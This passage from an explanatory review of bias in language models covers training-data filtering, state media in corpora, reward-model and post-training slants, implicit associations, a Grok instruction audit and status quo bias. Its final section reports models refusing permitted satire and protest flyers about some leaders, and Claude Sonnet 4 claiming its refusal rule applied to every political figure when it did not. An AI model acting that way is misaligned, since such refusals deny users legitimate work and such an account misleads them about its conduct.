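Those filters introduce slants of their own. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many corpora draw on. One was a list of sexual words of the kind Bender and colleagues had criticised. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, this list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged the first group slightly less often than the second. The filters differed even more on flagged sentences mentioning Central Americans. The sexual word list flagged 99.3% of them, while a program trained on posts from banned Reddit communities flagged 0.4%.

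Two linguistics students read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the figure may overstate how often filters err. It still suggests that filters remove a lot of harmless writing about particular groups.

Developers also filter for quality, often by training a program to recognise text that resembles a trusted source. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), filters modelled on Wikipedia and similar text tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. By selecting for style, a developer can give opinions from these areas a larger share of the corpus without preferring the opinions themselves.

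A filter that works well in English may fail in another language, where words are longer or punctuation follows different rules. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual corpus, therefore adapts its filtering thresholds to each language. Its comparison of methods excluded settings that removed nothing and settings in which a single filter would have removed more than 75% of some language's text. Where little text remains, one prolific publisher can supply a large part of it.

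Filtering can also counteract a slant. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model meant to represent languages more equally. Its developers blocked websites linked to Russian propaganda, which removed about 5% of their Russian documents. They had to judge which sites spread propaganda.

### Do models share the politics of their corpora?

Some developers publish their training data, which lets researchers compare a model's political leanings with those of the text it learned from. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues did this in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) for three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, which learned from different collections of mostly English text. They took large random samples of documents and had other language models label each as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents were politically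 engaged, and of these, left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones. The labelling missed left-leaning texts more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

The team then compared the positions in the documents with the models' answers on eight issues, such as migration and the welfare state. They measured the models' positions using 239 statements from European voting guides, with many variations in wording. The correlation between a model's positions and those in its training data averaged 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. On law and order, most of the training datasets showed no strong leaning, and neither did most of the models' answers.

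This may help explain the liberal lean of GPT-4o's strike summary. A corpus can over-represent extremist views, as Bender and colleagues expected, and still contain more left-leaning than right-leaning political writing. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's corpus, so nobody outside the company can check whether its political writing leans left.

A correlation of 0.88 is also weaker evidence than it appears. It is based on eight issues, and the pretraining corpora correlated even more closely with one another (0.96 on average) than with the models. A model would probably have matched a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues stress that they found an association, and that changing the data might not change a model's positions in proportion. The similarity between the corpora does suggest that the usual filtering seldom reverses the political slant of web text,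 though it changed the strength of that slant on some issues.

### State media in the training data

In the May 2026 *Nature* article that Hendrix described, Waight and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to trace a slant from its source to commercial chatbots. They combined six studies because they could not inspect the training data of the chatbots that mattered most.

Researchers started with text they could link to the Chinese state: about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. They searched for the same wording in the 189 million Chinese-language documents of CulturaX, an open corpus drawn from Common Crawl, counting a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. The share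 ranged from about 3% to 24% among documents that named certain political leaders or institutions, but was close to the overall rate among documents about football or the weather.

The overall share of 1.64% is about 12 times the 0.13% of documents that matched when the team ran the same search with a similar number of articles from Chinese Wikipedia. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, which the researchers wrote for general readers, gives a higher ratio of 41 to 1. But that ratio counts only pages on Wikipedia's own site and leaves out copies on other sites, so the ratio of 12 is the fairer comparison.

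Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company, a machinery manufacturer and a library of online fiction. Most matching documents shared only passages with the state's articles, and much of the overlap was standard official language that had spread across the Chinese internet. Blocking a list of propaganda sites, as TildeOpen's developers did for Russian, would probably leave most of this text in place.

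The researchers tested whether commercial models had been trained on the same wording. They took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state's articles, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether its output closely matched the rest. Five GPT and Claude models produced a close match for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. A model could have learned an official slogan from any site that repeats it, so the researchers also tested random three-sentence passages from scripted articles. The models reproduced some of these too, which suggests that their training corpora contained whole articles.

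To test whether such text affects a model's answers, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining with one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other news from state-controlled media on similar subjects, or ordinary documents from CulturaX. They then used the same English examples to train every version to answer questions. GPT-4o judged whether each version's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than those of a version without the extra text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the new version gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two versions were equally favourable.

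All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to China's government, but scripted news had the strongest effect. This difference matters because Chinese-language writing might favour the government for reasons unrelated to scripted news, such as its writers' opinions. After training on 64,000 documents, the version given scripted news described China as a democratic country and not an autocracy, while the version given ordinary web text still described it as autocratic. The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over most to languages with related writing systems, especially Japanese.

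The 80% measures how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of state media in a commercial model. Text used late in training tends to have more influence, and these articles came after everything else in pretraining. In a commercial corpus, such articles are mixed with much other text.

If language matters in this way, we would expect a commercial chatbot to praise China's government more in Chinese than in English. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated the answers so that the nine research assistants comparing them could not tell which language each prompt had been in. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. On other subjects the figure was 52.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.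 When language models judged the answers instead, the figure for China rose from 72.6% for GPT-3.5 to 84.0% for GPT-4o, and from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The pattern also held for questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, so the researchers' choice of questions is less likely to explain it.

The last study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. It covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that one government's media policy could plausibly dominate the text in that language. Where the press was less free, the models' answers were more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. Where the press was freest, the answers differed little or were slightly more critical in the national language.

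Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much text exists in their languages, so a comparison between countries cannot rule out every alternative explanation. The researchers did rule out the possibility that models are simply more positive in some languages than in others, because the pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages. A separate test with vaccination schedules suggested that other institutions with consistent messages can affect models in a similar way, so the mechanism is not specific to propaganda and might help a health authority as much as a ministry of information.

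The article spent almost a year and a half in review, and by then companies had essentially retired the models it covered. The team therefore repeated the analyses with newer models, including GPT-5.5, and found the same pattern. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The newer models also completed the state's phrases at much higher rates than the older ones had.

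Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they collected only part of the text that the Chinese state influences, and that they could not observe a commercial model trained without such text. They accept that each result on its own could have another cause, but think state influence on the corpus best explains the six studies together. That seems fair. The studies make it very likely that state media contribute to the difference between languages, but do not show how large that contribution is.

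### Changing the corpus and retraining

With a small enough model, researchers can change the corpus, retrain the model from scratch and see how the bias changes. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) did this in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* with models trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age 13. Words for men and boys made up 2.07% of the corpus, and words for women and girls made up 1.03%. They measured bias by giving the models pairs of sentences or continuations, one stereotypical and one not, and recording how often each model assigned the stereotypical version a higher probability.

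First they balanced the corpus by adding a gender-reversed copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which made the corpus 59% larger. The retrained model showed clearly less bias. To check whether the extra text alone had this effect, they also trained a model on a corpus with the same number of randomly chosen sentences duplicated. Its bias fell only slightly, so most of the improvement came from the balance between genders.

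About 3.4% of the sentences in the collection were toxic or hateful, even though it included much speech and writing for children. Removing them reduced bias substantially, while removing the same number of harmless sentences did not reduce it as much. When a larger language model rewrote the toxic sentences instead, bias fell surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting introduced that model's own biases.

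These experiments are stronger evidence than any correlation that the content of a corpus causes bias. Their weakness is that the models were quite unlike a modern chatbot. They were small, worked only in English and learned mainly by filling in missing words, not by continuing a text. Choosing between two sentences is also a much simpler task than writing a summary of a strike. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using such models to find promising methods, then testing those methods on larger models.

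Access to the training data of commercial models would show how much state media or left-leaning writing a corpus contains, and whether the filters had removed it, but not how much that text affected the models' answers. To measure that effect, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the suspect text and one without. Removing a few websites would not be enough in the Chinese case, because most of the copied wording is elsewhere. Waight and colleagues considered training many models from scratch on different mixtures of text but found it too expensive, so the companies that already train large models are best placed to run such a test. They would also need to compare the two models both before and after post-training, because *It's the humans, not the data* found that bias about international conflicts enters at that stage.

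## How human feedback and later training add, keep or hide bias

Post-training starts from a model that already has leanings from its pretraining data. This training can cancel a leaning, strengthen it, leave it unchanged or add a new one. A short formula shows when each happens and helps explain why a leaning that nobody objects to tends to survive.

### How choices become rewards

The best-known way to train an assistant on comparisons by people, called raters or annotators, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the developer trains the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly, but also penalises it for moving too far from the earlier model, which was trained on worked examples. The penalty is necessary because the reward model is an imperfect substitute for human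 judgement, and an assistant trained only to score highly can end up giving worse answers.

The scores usually come from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns paired comparisons into ratings:

*Chance that a rater prefers A to B:* P = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and only their difference matters. If raters like both answers equally, the difference is zero. If they choose A three times out of four, the difference is ln 3, or about 1.10.

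In the last stage, the ideal result of the training is:

*New probability of an answer:* π_new(y|x) ∝ π_old(y|x) · exp(β·r(x, y))

The new probability of answer y to prompt x is proportional to its old probability times an exponential of its reward. β sets the balance between the reward and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Real training only approximates this result. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative without a separate reward model, relies on the same formula.

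Suppose the starting model favours answer A over answer B by 3 to 1, and raters are indifferent. The rewards are equal, so both probabilities grow by the same factor and the ratio stays at 3 to 1. A leaning can therefore survive without any rater approving of it. To cancel it, B's reward has to exceed A's by a certain amount:

*Reward gap that cancels the leaning:* r_B − r_A = ln 3 / β ≈ 1.10 / β

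If β is 1, raters have to choose B three times out of four. If β is 5, a gap of 0.22 is enough, so raters only have to choose B about 55% of the time.

A high β can also make a leaning much stronger. If raters choose A 60% of the time, the gap in A's favour is ln 1.5. With β at 5, this multiplies the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. The original odds of 3 to 1 become almost 23 to 1, so the model gives A about 96% of the time.

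### Reward models with leanings of their own

In these examples, the reward model records the raters' choices accurately. But its scores can also include leanings that no rater expressed, inherited from the pretrained model it was built on. Brian Christian and colleagues measured such leanings in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They tested ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama, with prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a possible reply.

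In earlier work, the team had noticed that two reward models from the same developer disagreed, although both were trained on identical preference data. The one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. The larger study found that this was part of a pattern across 54 prompts. The Llama group ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than the Gemma group did, while the Gemma group ranked words about relationships higher. The difference reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, so the reward models were not simply favouring certain words regardless of the question.

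The pretrained models already showed the same difference, before any human feedback. Christian and colleagues also compared the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama, in 21 combinations of sizes. In every combination, "Freedom" was relatively more likely from Llama and "Love" from Gemma, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

To find out how long such a difference lasts, the team trained its own reward models on Gemma and Llama with the same data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Across runs of different sizes, the difference between Gemma and Llama became small after roughly 100,000 comparisons, but both still differed from a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly. However, their training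 method was designed to preserve the pretrained model's ability to write text, and it may have preserved the model's leanings as well.

The pretrained model can therefore influence the formula's result twice, through the old probability and through the reward. If raters are indifferent between A and B but the reward model inherits a slight preference for A, the ratio of A to B will rise above 3 to 1. The experiments don't show how much this changes a finished assistant, because the team scored mostly single words and trained only small reward models.

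### Who the raters are and whose opinions score well

Companies pay raters to do this work, often as contractors or through online crowdwork platforms. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that developers rarely explain what role the raters' judgements should play. Raters might stand in for the developer, who cannot judge every answer. They might supply evidence about questions of fact, in which case their expertise matters. Or they might speak for the public, which would require a representative sample. Many developers check raters against the developers' own labels, which makes sense only if the raters are stand-ins. A company that drops raters for disagreeing with its labels moves its own preferences into the reward model, and the resulting slant is closer to deliberate than to passive.

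Hiring more raters does not remove a preference that most of them share. Suppose 60% of all possible raters prefer the warmer of two answers, and the developer goes by majority vote. A panel of three will choose the warmer answer about 65% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. With the larger panel, the preference of the other 40% almost disappears from the data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that working conditions could cause such shared preferences, and they propose to test this. Raters who spend weeks on distressing material might, for instance, start to favour answers that offer immediate emotional comfort. They also cite earlier research in which people tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user's views.

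Raters' identities are usually confidential, but researchers can examine the reward models trained on their ratings. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven open reward models with Americans' answers to 493 survey questions. Elle had each model score every answer option, then converted the scores into percentages, treating the model like a surveyed population. The models varied considerably in how closely they matched people overall, but the groups they matched best were mostly the same. These included people from the American South, people with less formal education and people earning under $30,000 a year. The models matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views poorly.

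This result is surprising because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite evidence that language datasets and models tend to align with white, young and college-educated people in Western countries. The method may partly explain it. A reward model that gives every option a similar score will look like a group whose members are evenly divided, so the ranking could reflect how much each group's members disagree as well as what they believe. The reward models also date from 2024 or earlier. Elle tried to correct them by telling them to answer as a member of a particular group, but this brought them hardly any closer to that group's opinions.

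Dialect allows a cleaner test of equal treatment, because researchers can change the form of a text while keeping its meaning. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested how ten reward models scored the same correct answers to reasoning problems when each problem was written once in Standard American English and once in African American Vernacular English. A reward model that judged only the content would score both versions equally. Eight of the ten showed small but measurable differences, which did not consistently favor one dialect. On average, the standard version scored higher for problems about algorithms, while the African American Vernacular version scored higher for problems about logic and planning.

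Small differences in score can still matter when two answers are close. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) lists cases in which a reward model reversed its choice between two answers when the text was in African American English. Many of these reversals went against the aim of rewarding helpful and harmless answers. Erratic scores also make a reward model less suitable for correcting inequalities from earlier stages. Elle found that the share of problems language models solved was about 3 percentage points lower when the problems were worded in African American English.

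### National preferences before and after post-training

*It's the humans, not the data*, by Stuart Bladon and Brinnae Bent of Duke University, provides the strongest evidence that post-training can add a bias. For each of seven companies, three Western and four Chinese, they tested a base model, which has only been through pretraining, and the chat model the company made from it.

Bladon and Bent wrote 79 short scenarios about disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft crosses a border, the other country shoots it down, and the two governments disagree about whether the intrusion was deliberate. The model had to choose A or B to say which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which acted less justifiably. A real preference should reverse the answer between the two questions, but a habit of choosing A should not. They also swapped the order of the countries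 and which one was the aggressor. Their main results use the 31 scenarios with the most coherent answers, averaged over 28 pairs of countries.

They report preferences in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so zero is neutral. In English, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 for preference towards China, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The preference extended beyond sensitive subjects such as sovereignty, even to invented countries. Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest.

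In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the model in the direction its maker's nationality would suggest. All three Western models moved away from China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. The exception was Yi, from 01.AI.

Six out of seven is weak evidence, because a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight if each model had moved at random (p = 0.125). A test that also took the size of each shift into account gave a stronger result (p = 0.032), but Qwen contributed much of the total, and it was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China. For Western models, moving in the maker's direction meant only moving away from China. The chat version of the French model Mistral was unfavourable to France in English (−1.46) and mildly favourable in French (+0.45).

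The models were small by commercial standards, and forcing a choice between A and B may exaggerate what users would see. Bladon and Bent ran a second test in which the chat models explained their reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing. Six of the seven still leaned in the same direction. But Qwen's preference fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and its final choices were almost evenly divided between China and its opponents.

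A more basic problem is that a neutral score does not prove that a base model has no preference, because the model has not learned to answer questions. The base version of Mistral put almost no probability on either A or B, so its score is nearly meaningless. Bladon and Bent accept that post-training may sometimes reveal an existing preference, but argue that this is less likely for Qwen, whose base version put almost all its probability on the two letters and still showed no preference.

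They also cannot show which part of post-training is responsible, because companies disclose too little about it. The "humans" in the title may be raters, the people who wrote the examples or the staff who chose the safety rules. A large shift also doesn't prove that anyone intended it. With β at 5, a model would move from −0.15 to +2.91 if raters chose the answer friendlier to China about 65% of the time.

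### Reconciling this with the evidence on corpora

Findings conflict most sharply on how Chinese text affects a model. Waight and colleagues found that extra pretraining on Chinese text made Llama 2 more favourable to China's government. Qwen's corpus was mostly Chinese, according to Bladon and Bent, yet its base version showed no preference for China. The simplest corpus theory, that a country's text automatically makes a model favour that country, cannot explain the Qwen result.

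The two experiments, however, tested their models at different stages of training. Waight and colleagues trained every version of Llama 2 to answer questions before testing it, so a leaning from the corpus could appear in the answers. Bladon and Bent tested base models without that step. The experiments also asked different questions, and someone can describe a government favourably and still think it was wrong to shoot down an aircraft.

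In Bladon and Bent's results, all seven base models were more favourable to China when the scenarios were in Chinese than in English, which fits the corpus evidence well. The differences were mostly small, from 0.06 to 0.81, but if language had no effect, all seven would point the same way only about one time in 64. The average effect was larger in the chat models (about 0.52, against 0.32 in the base models), but the chat models varied so much that the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.66). Because the base models already showed the effect, at least some of it probably comes from pretraining.

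Most of the remaining findings are compatible because they concern different leanings. Raters rarely have to choose between love and freedom, so their feedback is unlikely to change what a model learned about them from its corpus. The same may be true of the cognitive biases in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, which came mainly from pretraining. A company's examples, raters and rules are more likely to push a model toward one side on questions of blame between countries, even if only by accident. Ceron and colleagues found that models closely matched their corpora on issues such as migration and welfare, which is what we would expect if post-training left those positions roughly unchanged.

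A better test would follow one model through every stage of training and measure the same preference after each. Bladon and Bent suggest doing this with Olmo, an open model whose developers publish intermediate versions.

### Removing open prejudice while associations remain

Developers use post-training to counter some biases, especially racism and sexism, and by the usual tests they have largely succeeded. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, gave GPT-4 questions whose answers were not in the text but could be guessed from a stereotype. In 98% of cases, GPT-4 correctly answered that it did not have enough information.

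Bai and colleagues then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a test modelled on the Implicit Association Test. Each model had to write one of two labels next to each word in a list. In one typical reply, GPT-4 put "white" next to all eight pleasant words, such as "marvelous" and "joyful", and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones. The score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the model labelled every word according to the stereotype and 0 means no pattern. Across the eight models, they found 19 of the 21 stereotyped associations they tested, including men with science and older people with negative words. Larger models tended to show stronger associations.

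One possible explanation is that the reward depends on the prompt as well as the answer. When a prompt openly invites prejudice, raters strongly prefer the answer that refuses, so the reward gap is large and the old leaning disappears. When a prompt asks the model to sort a list of words or suggest who should run a workshop, raters may see nothing to object to in either answer. The reward gap is then close to zero and the old ratio remains, as in the 3-to-1 example. If this is right, Marin-Llobet and colleagues are correct that training hides some biases without removing them, though this can happen without anyone intending it.

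*Aligned but Blind* (2025) reports that alignment training strengthened the hidden association. A base model linked negative words to "black" in 64.1% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased model. After alignment training, the figure was 91.4%, although open bias had fallen. When the prompts used names associated with racial groups, the trained model's figure dropped to 38.5%. The trained model apparently treated "black" and "white" as colours unless the prompt made it clear that the subject was people, and its training against racism had no effect when it treated them as colours. Some of the association may be with the colour rather than with people, in which case tests that use these two words overstate prejudice against people.

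That objection does not apply to words with only one meaning. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. None showed bias when asked directly, yet in most categories they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found the same contrast between open and hidden stereotypes in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest version of Llama 3.1. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* used medical versions of the test and measured an average score of 0.38. The more capable models again scored higher.

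Models that reason before they answer can show much less implicit bias. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated 15 of the tests from Bai and colleagues on newer models, with and without a reasoning step. Reasoning reduced the average bias score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.41 without reasoning and o3 scored 0.13 with it, but these are different models, so reasoning may not explain all of the difference. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 hardly improved.

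Reasoning helped most with well-known stereotypes, such as those linking race with guilt or women with family. It made almost no difference to words about skin tone or weight, which also have many innocent uses. Apsel and Jones then tested neutral words that usually appear alongside positive or negative ones, such as "restore" and "cause", and reasoning did not reduce those associations either. Reasoning therefore does not seem to weaken learned associations in general. More likely, it lets some models identify a stereotype and respond as post-training trained them to. The differences between companies would then reflect differences in that training.

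All these tests require the model to sort words into two groups, something few users ask for, and they count any regular pattern as bias. Bai and colleagues therefore also gave the models small decisions to make, which were biased too, but less strongly.

### A slant from one written instruction

A deployer's instructions can also introduce a slant, which is much easier to trace. On X, readers can press the "Explain this post" button to get background from Grok on another user's post. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) recreated this feature and changed Grok's instructions one line at a time, which they could do because X publishes them.

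The researchers had Grok write five explanations of each of 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Each explanation contained three claims, for a total of 1,170. The researchers used another language model, GPT-5.4, to classify whether each claim favoured one side. Of the claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half of the claims were supportive and 4% were opposed. After allowing for repeated claims about the same post, Grok was about 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one.

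The instructions contain four guidelines on what makes a good explanation. Tsirtsis and colleagues reran the test with each one removed in turn. Only one significantly increased the slant, the guideline that Grok should provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", where "based" is internet slang for unafraid of unpopular opinions. It accounted for about 20 of the 24 percentage points, and the difference that remained without it was not statistically significant.

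The audit covers one subject and a small set of old posts, and it used Grok through xAI's developer interface instead of the button itself. But its conclusion about the cause is firmer than anything available for Qwen, because the researchers removed the suspected cause and most of the slant disappeared. It is less certain that X wanted this result. The guideline does not mention abortion, and whoever wrote it may not have considered how Grok would apply it there. X could remove most of the slant by deleting a sentence, whereas a company that found a similar slant in its reward model would have to collect new comparisons or retrain.

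## How much bias appears in ordinary answers, and why users do not see it

Passive bias is a pattern across many answers, and a user usually sees only one. Tsirtsis and colleagues needed 1,170 claims to measure Grok's slant on abortion, but a reader who asks Grok to explain a post gets three claims.

### How many answers it takes to detect a lean

Suppose an auditor writes pairs of matched questions, one from each side of a dispute, and records which side gets the more favourable answer. An even-handed chatbot would favour each side in half of the pairs, while one with a slight lean might favour the same side in 55% of them. By the usual conventions, the auditor accepts a 5% risk of accusing an even-handed chatbot and wants an 80% chance of catching a leaning one. That requires:

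*Comparisons needed:* n = [(1.96·√(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84·√(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.5)]² ≈ 780

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The last number in the formula is the size of the lean. Because the result is squared, halving the lean roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. Detecting a 60 to 40 split takes about 190 comparisons, and detecting a 52 to 48 split takes about 4,900.

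Someone who made one comparison a day would need more than two years to make 780. Each comparison would need a different question, because repeating one question shows only how the chatbot treats that question. A handful of comparisons is almost useless. The leaning chatbot would have about a 50% chance of favouring the side it leans toward in at least six of ten comparisons, and an even-handed chatbot would have about a 38% chance of favouring that side at least six times.

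Most users have no reason to make comparisons, and a chatbot's format does not encourage it. Researchers quoted in The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* blame "the oracular way in which chatbots present information", with one concise, authoritative reply in a text box. A page of search results at least puts competing sources side by side.

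### Stated opinions and everyday tasks

The quickest way to test a model for bias is to ask for its opinion. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) tested the environmental attitudes of 31 models this way. The models often voiced progressive views, but their answers shifted with the user's stated ideology.

Such direct tests are easy to run, but a model that declines to give an opinion on immigration might still write a one-sided essay about it. Researchers therefore also test models on the tasks people give them. *IssueBench* (2025) combined 3,916 templates for writing requests, drawn from real conversations, with 212 political issues, each framed in three ways. This produced about 2.5 million prompts, enough to detect a very small lean on many separate issues.

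AI models show little bias in some everyday tasks. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, had four models write neutral summaries of reports on 1,018 political events, all from centrist news outlets. They measured how closely each summary resembled left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same event. Most summaries were about equally close to both. Gemini's were closer to the right-leaning coverage than GPT's were, but by only 0.005 on a scale where identical texts score 1.

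This result is reassuring about summaries, but it has two limits. Each model was condensing a centrist article, which left little room to change the emphasis, whereas GPT-4o had to select what to include about the Seattle strike. The measure also compares the overall meaning of two texts, so it could easily miss one loaded word.

Editing should leave a model even less freedom, since the text already contains an opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested this before they turned to Grok. They gave eight open models and one commercial model (GPT-5.6 Luna) sentences and social media posts that people had written on 13 contested topics, including gun control, nuclear energy and feminism. They told the models to turn each sentence into a post, or improve an existing post, while preserving the writer's voice and meaning.

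The researchers scored each text from 0 (firmly against the topic) to 1 (firmly in favour), using five programs that compare it with human-written examples for and against. They subtracted the original's score from the edited version's and averaged the differences. Their main analysis left out edits that reversed the writer's position, because a user would probably notice and reject them.

The models shifted posts in consistent directions, which were mostly the same across companies. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made short posts more favourable on every topic except atheism. The topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so no ordinary political outlook would explain the pattern. A habit of replacing hostile wording with friendlier wording might explain it better, though not the result for atheism.

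A user could easily mistake such a change for better writing. In a hypothetical example from Tsirtsis and colleagues, a user writes in a draft that AI "might be a useful tool" in education. The improved version begins "Let's embrace the potential of AI", and the user publishes it because it is more engaging. LinkedIn offered a feature of this kind for more than two years before withdrawing it in 2026. If many people accept such edits, the changes may also spread through a social network, a process that Tsirtsis and colleagues model mathematically.

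Models' stated opinions predicted their editing bias only moderately well. Across models and topics, the correlation between a model's stated opinion and the direction in which its edits pushed posts was 0.41, so stated opinions account for roughly a sixth of the variation in editing bias (0.41² ≈ 0.17). The models spoke favourably of atheism when asked directly, but their edits made posts less favourable to it. A developer who corrected only the stated opinion could leave the editing bias in place or make it worse.

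### Advice that depends on what already exists

A test that looks only for left-wing or right-wing leanings will miss other slants. One is status quo bias: people tend to demand stronger reasons for changing something than for leaving it alone. *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (University of Waterloo, 2026) describes a study in which Seth Wynes and colleagues tested 11 models for this bias with nearly 55,000 prompts about cars, recipes, home heating and policies that affect the climate.

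The policy questions were the most tightly controlled. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), Wynes and colleagues wrote 24 scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off in each from 1% to 100%. They presented every version once as a new plan and once as an existing one, and collected 28,800 answers from six models. In one scenario, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should have to pause during bird migration, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advises against requiring the pause. When the staffer instead asks about repealing a pause already in force, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

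On average, the models backed existing plans about 70% of the time and new ones about 34% of the time. ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of approval were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The two averages imply a ratio of about 4.5 (2.33 divided by 0.52), so the higher figure presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between scenarios. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which model was answering, so asking a second chatbot would seldom have exposed the bias. A staffer also has no reason to ask about the same policy twice, once as an existing plan and once as a new one.

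The evidence from household decisions is weaker. The models were more likely to recommend an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, but Wynes and colleagues call this result tentative. They found no strong sign of status quo bias in advice on recipes or home heating.

Kunkel and colleagues' findings make the policy result more surprising, because one might expect models that voice green opinions to favour green policies. But the questions in the two studies were different, and a general preference for existing arrangements can favour either side of an environmental dispute. In the turbine example, it favoured protecting birds in one version and preserving emissions savings in the other.

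### Leaders whom models decline to criticise

A bias can also affect whether a model answers at all. The Oversight Board is a panel of outside experts that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers sent ten models from six companies the same seven requests about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The team repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 responses.

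The models refused 14% of requests for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick when the target was in one of the freer places, and 34% when it was in one of the restrictive ones. They refused requests for an opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job, 41% of the time for both groups, so a study that counted only those refusals would have found no difference.

The opinions did differ between freer and restrictive governments. Models that answered were more likely to tell users to support the freer ones, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. They usually justified the second answer by citing the danger to protesters rather than praising the government.

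Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a flyer criticising the king of Thailand, the crown prince of Saudi Arabia or Xi Jinping, but fulfilled every request for one criticising Donald Trump or King Charles. When it refused a request about the president of Turkey, it wrote that its rule applied to "any political figure, regardless of country". A user who saw only that reply would reasonably conclude that Claude treated all leaders alike. Other models behaved differently, and Grok 4 Fast produced every flyer and limerick requested.

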